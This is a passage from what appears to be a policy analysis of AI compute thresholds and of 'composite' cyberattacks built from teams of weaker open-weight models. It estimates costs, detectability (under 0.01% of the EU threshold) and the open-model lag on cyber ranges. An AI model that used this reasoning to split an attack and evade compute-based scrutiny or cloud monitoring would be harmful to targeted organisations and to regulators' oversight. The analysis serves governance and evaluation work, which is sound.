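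Both limits also assume that an exchange rate measured on teams of ten holds for teams of a thousand. This is doubtful because the teams in the grid shared a fixed budget. Each of a thousand members would have a thousandth of it and might use most of that reading messages. If so, the limits for large teams are stricter than necessary. The assumed link between compute and strength probably makes the limits too loose, since better training methods and distillation produce stronger models from the same compute. The calculation also applies to a proxy task, which may be easier to divide than the real one.

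Setting a compute threshold would be much simpler if models below some minimum strength gained nothing from working in teams. Suppose that minimum corresponded to 10²⁵ training operations. An attacker could then run any number of weaker models and do no better than with one, so the threshold would never need to fall below 10²⁵. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover every useful component, while the American threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some.

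The best evidence for a minimum so far is Sander and colleagues' finding that teams didn't help GPT-5-nano, but OpenAI hasn't published that model's training compute. I don't think anyone can currently say whether there is a minimum, or how many training operations it would be.

### Whether thresholds can still work

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds only decide who gets scrutiny. The EU's presumption is open to challenge, and California's duties are mostly to publish and report, so a rough filter is good enough even if it catches some harmless models. This is a fair answer to the complaint that compute is an imprecise measure of danger, but a weaker answer to the problem of composites, because the large model gets scrutiny and the attacker's small ones don't. Regulators could partly fix this by asking developers of covered models to test them in teams with the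 best open models. Somebody else, probably a government institute, would still have to test teams made up entirely of small models.

A second reply, that running large numbers of models is expensive and easy to notice, seems weak for a single attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) reports that a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a hundred components each used that many tokens, the attack would cost about $4,600 with GLM-5.2 and $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

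It would also be hard to spot. The hundred components would process 10 billion tokens, which would take a model with 40 billion active parameters about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than 0.01% of the EU's training threshold. The reply is stronger for large campaigns. Attacking ten thousand organisations at $4,600 each would cost $46 million, and a cloud company might well notice a customer using that much hardware.

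Cheap runs don't prove that weak models can replace strong ones. One Opus 4.5 run costs about as much as 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs, but DeepSeek made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than the best models of its time. An exchange-rate experiment would measure whether 71 copies of DeepSeek could make up the difference.

The third difficulty is that the models available to attackers keep improving. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

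The short-task figure is probably more relevant to composites, since each component does only a short piece of the work. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled on the ranges because a step was too hard or because they couldn't sustain a long attack. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. Evaluators could test this by giving a team of GLM-5.2 copies the same 100 million tokens and a shared log. If the team got well past step 11, the lag on long attacks would be partly due to how the work is organised, and attackers could shorten it without waiting for a better model.

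The lag varies by skill. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested a newer open model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks and couldn't complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on outside data.

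Open models lag closed ones by a few months. As they catch up, a closed model's marginal contribution shrinks, which strengthens a safety case based on it, so a developer who restricts access now may have less reason to do so next year. An inability case for a small model gets weaker over the same period, because attackers can pair the model with better partners. A developer who took GLM-5.2 as the best available partner in June 2026 would have had to repeat the tests once Kimi K3 overtook it.
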